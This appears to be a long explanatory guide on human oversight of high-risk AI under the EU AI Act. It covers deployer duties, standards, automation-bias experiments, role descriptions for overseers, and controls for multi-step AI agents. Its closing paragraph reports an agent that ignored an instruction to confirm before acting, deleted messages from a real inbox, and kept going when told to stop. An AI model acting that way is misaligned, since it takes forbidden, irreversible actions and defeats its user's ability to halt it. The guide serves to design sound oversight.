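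Article 26, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time could only fall under "support", and the Act gives no figure for it. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. The caseworker in the rent case had forty-one files to deal with in a day. No provision sets a maximum, so an authority that wanted to object would have to argue that this workload left her without the necessary support.

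Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. This duty is hard to meet unless someone in the organisation has the power to suspend the system and the overseers know how to reach that person. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

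The duty to train overseers is stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which the European Parliament and Council softened in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. A short online course for all staff may satisfy the general duty but not the duty to train the people who oversee a high-risk system.

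### Which technical standards exist

The Act describes the results providers must achieve and leaves much of the engineering detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these harmonised standards help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

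EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, which covers how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Conformity with EN 18286 therefore does not show that anyone can oversee a vendor's product.

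The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, reached public comment in August 2026. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, shows roughly what the draft covers. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on what to do when nobody could intervene in time. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, each with its own requirements. For biometric identification, it covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent. A clause on the limits of residual risk appears in the part about measures left to deployers, which suggests that the drafters want to restrict how much risk a provider can pass on to its customers.

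DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The final text could follow quickly, because the European bodies have allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a standard go into its next version, so a reported flaw could remain in the first edition.

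The draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so deployers will need other help. The international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also still a draft when its comment period closed in February 2026. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical advice to use until the harmonised standards are ready. The European Commission also plans guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

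### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to explain when oversight works. The paper defines effectiveness in terms of reducing risk. An overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions for reliably averting a risk: some action available to them would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

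The researchers deliberately left the definitions vague because the overseer of a factory robot needs different knowledge and powers from the overseer of a university admissions tool. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and the researchers did not try to set a minimum. Assessors can use the framework to find out what is missing, but they have to decide how much is enough.

The researchers also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it. An organisation that appoints such a person does not have effective oversight, and it may blame that person unfairly after an accident.

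The abilities in Article 14 cover some of the conditions better than others. Being able to override and stop the system gives the overseer causal power, while understanding the system and interpreting its output provide epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias contributes to self-control, but an exhausted caseworker who is fully aware of the bias can still give in to it. Article 14 does not mention the overseer's intentions, so the deployer has to deal with them through pay, targets and management.

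### Power to intervene

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the overseer make a difference. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where people routinely ignore what the overseer does. Requiring a manager to approve every override can have much the same effect if the manager always refuses.

Designers can give overseers real power by holding each output until someone has reviewed it, making overrides take effect immediately, and making it as quick to override an output as to accept it. Overseers should also be able to take affected cases away from the system until a recurring error is fixed. An assessor can ask for the last three overrides and trace each one to the letter the affected person received. If staff cannot find any overrides, or the letters still contain the system's original decision, overseers probably cannot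 change decisions in practice.

England's 2020 exam grading failed this condition because Ofqual's advisory group had no power over the algorithm, which relied heavily on each school's past results. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but according to the EDPS, it was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Advisers without formal power can still have influence if they are free to publish their findings, which a non-disclosure agreement prevents. After the government dropped the algorithm's grades, students could use their teachers' assessments instead, and the head of Ofqual resigned later that month.

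Lack of power may also affect how overseers understand their work. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These impressions do not establish that participants watched the drone less carefully, although an overseer who feels unable to change anything has little reason to study the screen.

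### Access to relevant information

Overseers need to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it, but they do not need to understand everything about the system. The caseworker in the rent case does not need the model's source code, but she does need to see the record on which "undeclared partner" is based and how old it is, and to know that a shared address could also mean a flatmate.

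The provider can display the evidence next to the recommendation and document the system's known errors. The deployer can train overseers on real failures and choose people who know the field, since a reviewer without medical training cannot judge a diagnosis however clearly the screen presents it. Sterz and colleagues also suggest filtering the cases, for example with a tool that sets aside obviously fair hiring evaluations so the overseer can concentrate on the rest. Such a filter needs random checks, as the benefits agency's flags do.

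In the framework, time affects the other conditions rather than being one itself. Time pressure mainly reduces what overseers can find out, and in extreme cases it also removes their power to intervene, as when an override option disappears after a split second. Comparing the time a careful person needs to read a typical file with the time overseers actually spend on one will often reveal a shortage of time.

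In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to compare the treatments on patients' bills with a list of diagnoses for which it would accept them. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

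At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or more than 200 doctors reviewing files six hours a day for two months. Cigna objected that the system used simple sorting rather than AI, sped up payment for routine procedures and applied only after patients had been treated. If the reviews did come after treatment, no denial kept a patient from getting the care under review, but patients could still be left with the bill. The doctors had the authority and medical knowledge to reject a denial, but they had no information about the patient.

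Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Since January 2025, California law has required a qualified professional to consider the patient's own clinical history when a health plan decides whether care is medically necessary. A law that required only a doctor's signature would not have changed Cigna's procedure.

Sometimes the information needed for oversight never reaches the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on recruitment systems that use another company's language model. The provider of the recruitment system is legally responsible for the finished product but depends on the model's developer for technical details. If these are missing, the employer may struggle to oversee the system. The logistics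 company should therefore ask its vendor what the vendor does not know about the model, and treat a claim that there are no gaps as unsatisfactory.

### Control over one's own decision

Sterz and colleagues define overseers as having self-control if they can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through. Someone who slams a stop button by reflex when a robot is about to hit a colleague still has self-control under this definition. Overseers lack it if they have not slept or if their job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The researchers' example of such a job is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles on which hardly anything ever happens.

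Much of an overseer's ability to intervene depends on working conditions, such as shift length, breaks and varied tasks. Social media companies often outsource the review of posts flagged by their software to contract moderators. The EDPS notes that these moderators must judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without counselling. Signs that working conditions are weakening oversight include more missed errors towards the end of a shift and review times that barely vary between easy and difficult cases.

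Overseers must also be free to act on their judgement, and managers can take that freedom away even when the software allows overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Advisors could change the profile, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

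Advisors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This low rate is strong evidence that oversight failed, because the pressure on advisors is documented and three profiles can hardly have suited more than 99% of job seekers. Without such evidence, a low override rate would not prove failure, since a very accurate system would also produce one. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because the rules on the data it used belonged in an act of parliament, not because of the advisors' working conditions. The government ended the profiling the following year.

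In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth had told staff to keep older patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length predicted by an algorithm. For a 20-day prediction, that would leave staff less than five hours either way. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to decide on coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit by patients' families to proceed. Assessors should look for targets like this in managers' emails and appraisal forms, because the system's documentation is unlikely to include them.

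### Fitting intentions

Overseers with fitting intentions want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires but use them to reject highly ranked applicants of colour. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. A recruiter whose job is to invite the best candidates may also have to correct unfair rankings, which can mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

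The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in which 1,400 professionals made experimental hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system and some without. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Appointing well-meaning people is therefore not enough if they believe their employer has other priorities.

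A deployer can separate oversight from any job that conflicts with it and stop rewarding speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on design workshops and on research into what makes work satisfying, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating work makes good intentions more likely. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may also help, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can backfire, because someone who has to file a report after every override may prefer to accept a doubtful output. The agency could ask for a one-sentence reason whether the overseer accepts or overrides, so that accepting is no easier. It could also check the direction of the overrides. If caseworkers often turn awards into refusals and never the reverse, they are probably protecting the budget.

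The targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded volume. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax records, and in many cases it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without any income would be assigned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden earnings while unemployed. Checking her payslips would have revealed the mistake, but it would also have slowed staff down.

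The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It settled a class action in 2020, a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The EDPS holds that the employees had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, which makes this a failure of intentions. Management had made throughput the measure of good work, so the failure had little to do with the employees' character.

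### Writing the overseer's role description

A deployer can prevent many of these failures by putting the overseer's powers and limits in writing before the system starts. In May 2026 the EDPS published a list of controls for this purpose, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions and does not show compliance with any law, but its staffing controls suit other organisations too. For the caseworker in the rent case, they might lead to this:

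| Part of the role | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | You prevent wrongful refusals and awards that are too low. You are not responsible for how fast the agency decides. |
| Authority over a case | You may change any recommendation. Your decision takes effect at once and needs nobody's approval. |
| Authority over the system | If you suspect an error that affects many cases, you may halt all recommendations. Only the head of appeals may restart them. |
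| Workload | You review at most 18 proposed refusals a day. |
| Other tasks | You do no telephone or counter work during review hours. |
| Recovery | After a case that involves an eviction, you take 15 minutes away from reviewing. |
| Protection | Nobody may hold an override, or a halt made in good faith, against you in appraisals, pay or contract renewals. |
| Second reviewer | If a refusal could cost someone their home, a colleague decides the case separately, without seeing your decision. |
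| Escalation | If the two of you disagree, the head of appeals decides within two working days. Any current payment continues until then. |

The workload limit is 18 refusals a day for each caseworker, based on six hours of review at 20 minutes per refusal. The agency should measure the 20 minutes by timing experienced caseworkers on real files, including difficult ones. At 41 proposed refusals per caseworker a day, it would need more than twice as many caseworkers. It should find out whether it can afford them before it buys the system. Managers must also not turn the maximum into a quota, since that would recreate the targets of Robodebt in a milder form.

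The power to halt the whole system will worry managers most, because some halts will be false alarms. If each of six caseworkers wrongly stops the system for half a day once a year, the agency loses three working days of recommendations. It can reduce this loss by letting caseworkers halt one type of case, such as refusals based on housing records. Requiring a manager's permission would also reduce it, but the manager usually has to answer for the backlog and so has a reason to refuse. For the same reason, somebody outside the department should authorise the restart.

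The EDPS checklist also includes an escalation procedure, with a tie-breaker, for when an overseer disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. If deployers send every such disagreement to a senior manager before the override takes effect, the system's output becomes the default, and overseers will learn not to override it. It is safer to let the override stand and have the manager review it afterwards, unless acting on the override would itself do serious and irreversible harm.

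The agency must also schedule time for the second reviews. If three of the 18 refusals could lead to the loss of a home, reviewing them again takes a colleague an hour a day. The agency must lower that colleague's own quota to free the hour, or the colleague will rush the reviews.

The description must also state what the overseer needs to know. The checklist recommends an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires, training that covers known failures, and a review of the oversight procedure whenever the provider updates the system, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. If a wrongful refusal is still sent, the checklist recommends analysing its causes instead of looking for someone to blame. In the rent case, that analysis should begin with the manager's decision to assign the caseworker forty-one files.

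## Keeping overseers from deferring to the system

Even if the agency cuts the caseworker's load from forty-one files a day to eighteen and promises never to hold an override against her, she may sign a wrongful refusal because of automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, explains that this bias leads to errors of commission and omission. The caseworker makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, such as a refusal based on mistaking a flatmate for a partner. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem, such as an award that is too low, because the system did not flag it.

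Overseers can also reject correct outputs, which researchers call under-reliance. A caseworker who overrides sound recommendations harms people too, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by making overseers more suspicious.

### Why people check automation badly

Errors are usually rare. If 2% of the rent system's recommendations are wrong, a caseworker with eighteen files a day sees a wrong one about every three days. Checking the other files carefully takes effort and makes no difference to them. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own check when they already have a lot to think about.

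Past reliability also builds trust. After fifty correct recommendations, an overseer can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, but a wrong one looks just like the others. Language models make this worse because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones.

The first answer people see also affects how they read the evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who has just read "undeclared partner" will probably take a shared address as confirmation. If she had seen the address first, she might have thought of a flatmate. Advice from people can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

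### Supervising work that people no longer do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. She pointed out that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. Taking over also requires skills that operators used to maintain by doing the work by hand. The first people to supervise an automated plant can still draw on their years as manual operators, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

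In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) makes a similar argument about bone marrow samples. If AI does the routine cell counts, pathologists see fewer ordinary cells and may lose the trained eye they need to notice a miscount. Gitau offers no measurements, but researchers in Poland have some from colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

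The study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of skill loss, treats the result as an early signal. If it holds up, it is bad for oversight, because these doctors are also the ones who would have to notice what the tool misses.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

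In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. This is how often the radiologists chose the right category:

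| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The gap in accuracy reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez also notes that systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in hospitals.

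An eye-tracking study found omission errors among ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have missed the cancers mainly by failing to look closely, rather than by considering and dismissing them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

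In a larger experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the AI. Of the 290 errors they made with the AI, 132 (45.5%) were on scans that the AI got wrong but the same clinician had read correctly alone. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

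The percentage seems high partly because so few errors were left. The AI corrected 833 mistakes and caused 132, so removing it would have made the diagnoses worse. A more useful figure for oversight, calculated from the same data, is that clinicians switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong about a scan they had read correctly alone. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A deployer therefore learns little by asking overseers whether they defer to the system.

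These experiments used image classifiers or simulated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult a language model while working through six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and this half reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but the course did not fully protect them from bad advice.

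### When people reject correct advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) found both over-reliance and under-reliance in one experiment. They asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with a simulated recommendation, which was right two-thirds of the time. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

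| Condition | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| Wrong recommendation, explained by features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' scores, most of all when it came with an easy-to-follow explanation. Correct advice did not significantly improve scores, even though anyone who followed it would have scored 1. Across all recommendations, the clinicians did no better with advice than alone (0.356), while the simulated system by itself would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to be more confident and score lower.

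The hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which professionals followed fair and unfair recommendations equally often, is also evidence of under-reliance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people did sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

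Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either system. Yet even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Overseers can still pick up a system's bias even when they gain little from its advice. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic system tended to favour men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

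Something similar may happen with language models. In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked on difficult cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians consulted an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

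### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The combination did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

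The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). The researchers illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
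| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Participants who were right about hotel reviews only 55% of the time had little basis for overruling a system that was right 73% of the time. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a growing share of overseers probably check systems that outperform them at the task.

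Oversight can still be useful despite this, because beating the better of the two is a very demanding test. Gaube and colleagues also count oversight as effective when someone takes over from a failing system or detects its errors in time to reduce harm. An overseer who introduces three trivial mistakes and stops one wrongful eviction lowers average accuracy but may still be worth having. But a deployer should not assume that decisions improve just because a person makes the final choice.

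The task may also matter. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that the results differed from those of the GPT-4 trial because the output was easier to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a fluently argued diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but making output easy to verify is a sensible aim for designers.

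### What each design choice achieves and costs

There is more advice on reducing automation bias than evidence that the advice works. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended measures without assessing how well the measures worked.

Asking overseers to judge a case before seeing the output should reduce anchoring. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they liked the most effective designs least.

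Having people make their own judgement before they see the system's output only partly protects against deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before receiving an AI estimate. After seeing it, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25% in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Recording first estimates is useful even if it does not prevent deference, because the reversals could not be counted without them.

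The main drawback of having overseers reach their own judgment before seeing the system's is that it takes longer. The clinicians who read knee scans averaged 14 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it. If they had to reach their own diagnosis first, they would lose that one-third time saving and then spend more time comparing their diagnosis with the AI's.

**Showing uncertainty** is another common proposal, and the EDPS recommends using confidence scores to do it. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Gitau points out that modern neural networks are often overconfident. Even a well-founded score may not be enough. The clinicians in the knee study saw the AI's confidence, based on its record on earlier scans, and had been told not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. They still made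 the 132 errors. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing confidence made no significant difference.

A stronger measure is to withhold the least reliable outputs. For one range of uncertain outputs, the clinicians in the knee study were less accurate with the AI than without it. The researchers estimated from the existing answers, without running a new test, that hiding the outputs most likely to mislead would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, suggests that withholding outputs helps when people are better at the task than the model, but that showing everything works better when the model is more accurate. People also have to do the withheld cases, which are often the hardest, without the AI's help.

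Explanations are supposed to help overseers spot faulty reasoning, but they can make wrong advice more convincing, as they did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. In a chest X-ray study described by the Radiological Society of North America, physicians saw either a local explanation, which highlighted part of the image, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. Physicians given local explanations were more accurate than those given global ones when the AI was right (92.8% against 85.3%), but slightly less accurate when it was wrong (23.6% against 26.1%). Local explanations also led physicians to trust the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

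A hospital that cares only about average accuracy would choose the local explanations, because the AI is usually right, but someone who wants overseers to catch the AI's errors has no reason to prefer them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another experiment, in which clinicians who received biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Showing overseers the underlying record, such as the housing entry in the rent case, is probably more useful because they can check it themselves.

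Adding friction means making approval take some effort, for instance by requiring a short pause or a written reason. The waiting condition in Buçinca's experiment is evidence that this can help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, found that how thoroughly people verify recommendations affects the quality of their decisions, which is a reason to make them open the evidence before they can approve. A minute of friction on each of the caseworker's eighteen files would add 18 minutes to her day. But if the same box appears on every file, she will soon tick it without reading. Friction should be kept for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, and it should apply equally to accepting and overriding.

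**Rotating overseers between tasks** follows from Bainbridge's point that people struggle to monitor a system attentively for more than about half an hour. It suits people who watch a running system better than those who decide separate cases, whose work already has some variety. If overseers change tasks every 30 minutes and need two minutes to get into the new one, switching takes up about 7% of their working time. There is little direct evidence that rotation helps people catch AI errors. It also does nothing for professional skill if every task involves approving a system's output.

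Practice without the system addresses that problem. If a file takes 12 minutes without AI and eight with it, doing one file in ten without AI would add only 5% to the total time. Accuracy may suffer on those files if the system is better than the overseers, so the deployer can show them the system's recommendation after they decide but before the decision goes out. This gives overseers feedback on where they and the system tend to go wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked such feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override.

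### A loan review screen

Suppose a florist applies for a €12,000 bank loan to buy a delivery van. Her revenue fell to almost nothing for three months last spring because she had an operation, which she mentions in a letter. The bank's AI system treats the fall as a sign of a failing business.

In the bank's first design, the loan officer opens the file and sees "Refuse: 91% confidence" in red. Below it are three reasons, starting with "declining revenue", and a large "Confirm" button. To override the refusal, she has to fill in a six-field form. She opens the bank statements, sees that revenue did fall, and confirms the refusal after two minutes. The explanation persuades her because it is true, and she never opens the letter.

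A redesigned screen takes her through the same file in a different order:

| What the officer sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| The application, the letter and twelve months of statements, with no recommendation | Reads about the operation, enters "grant" as her provisional decision and notes her main reason |
| The recommendation to refuse, and a note that 14 of 100 similar borrowers fell behind on their payments | Notices that she and the system disagree |
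| The monthly revenue figures, with the three months that weighed most against the florist marked | Sees that they are the months of the operation |
| "Grant" and "Refuse" buttons of equal size, with one line for a reason in either case | Grants the loan and writes "Revenue fell during illness and has recovered" |
| A report some months later on how borrowers she approved are repaying | Learns whether her judgement was sound |

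The figure of 14 in 100 is easier to interpret than "91% confidence", but the officer should know that it covers only people the bank lent money to.

The redesign also guards against under-reliance. On another file, the officer might enter "grant" because an applicant wrote a good letter, then see that the system marked a second loan she overlooked. That loan gives her a concrete reason to change her mind, which is better than having to choose between her instinct and a percentage.

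The new procedure takes about eight minutes per file, or five hours and 20 minutes for 40 files a day, compared with 80 minutes under the first design. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable mainly in ambiguous cases. The bank might therefore use the full procedure only for the 12 files a day that the system recommends refusing, which would cut the total to about two and a half hours. But the officer would soon work out that any file without a recommendation is a proposed refusal, and this would anchor her towards refusing before she read the file.

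The bank can prevent this by mixing in 12 randomly chosen files that the system recommends approving. The officer then spends eight minutes on each of 24 files and two minutes on each of the other 16, or three hours and 44 minutes in all. The extra files also let her catch loans that the system should not have recommended, and keep her in practice on ordinary applications as well as doubtful ones.

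## Overseeing AI agents that act over many steps

The loan officer accepts or rejects one recommendation per file. An AI agent offers no such point of review, because it plans a task and carries it out through a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages. Suppose thirty applications at the rent agency are stuck because documents are missing, and the agency assigns an agent to get them moving. The agent takes 200 actions in twenty minutes as it requests records, merges duplicate files, updates case notes and writes to applicants and their employers.

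None of these actions is "the decision", and most look trivial. By the time there is a result to judge, the agent has already changed files and sent letters. The agent acts every six seconds, too fast for the caseworker to read along. Software developers, who were among the first to use agents widely, have the same problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote.

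Errors also build on one another. Suppose the agent merges the files of two men with the same name at action 12. It then adds up their incomes, finds the total too high, and writes to one man's employer to confirm his wage. Every step after the merger is correct given the merged file, so a caseworker who compares the letter with the file will find nothing wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this contamination, and distinguishes it from the simpler effect that more actions give more opportunities for error. Even the simpler effect is large. If each action is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, only 37% of runs with 200 actions will contain no errors.

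### Five choices to make before the agent starts

The deployer has to replace the missing point of review with several smaller controls. They draw on all three oversight models:

| Choice | At the rent agency | Oversight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do at all | Read housing records and edit case notes, but not change payments | Human-in-command |
| Which actions need approval | Letters to anyone outside the agency, and permanent deletions | Human-in-the-loop, for those actions only |
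| What the system logs | Every action, and the earlier results it relied on | Human-on-the-loop |
| When the agent must stop and ask | Two files have the same name but different dates of birth | Human-in-the-loop once it asks, under rules set by the person in command |
| How people halt it and undo its actions | A switch that cuts off its access, and a copy of each record before it changes | Human-on-the-loop for one run, human-in-command for withdrawing the agent |

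Limits on what the agent may do are the most dependable of these, if the deployer enforces them by withholding access. An instruction is much weaker. Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

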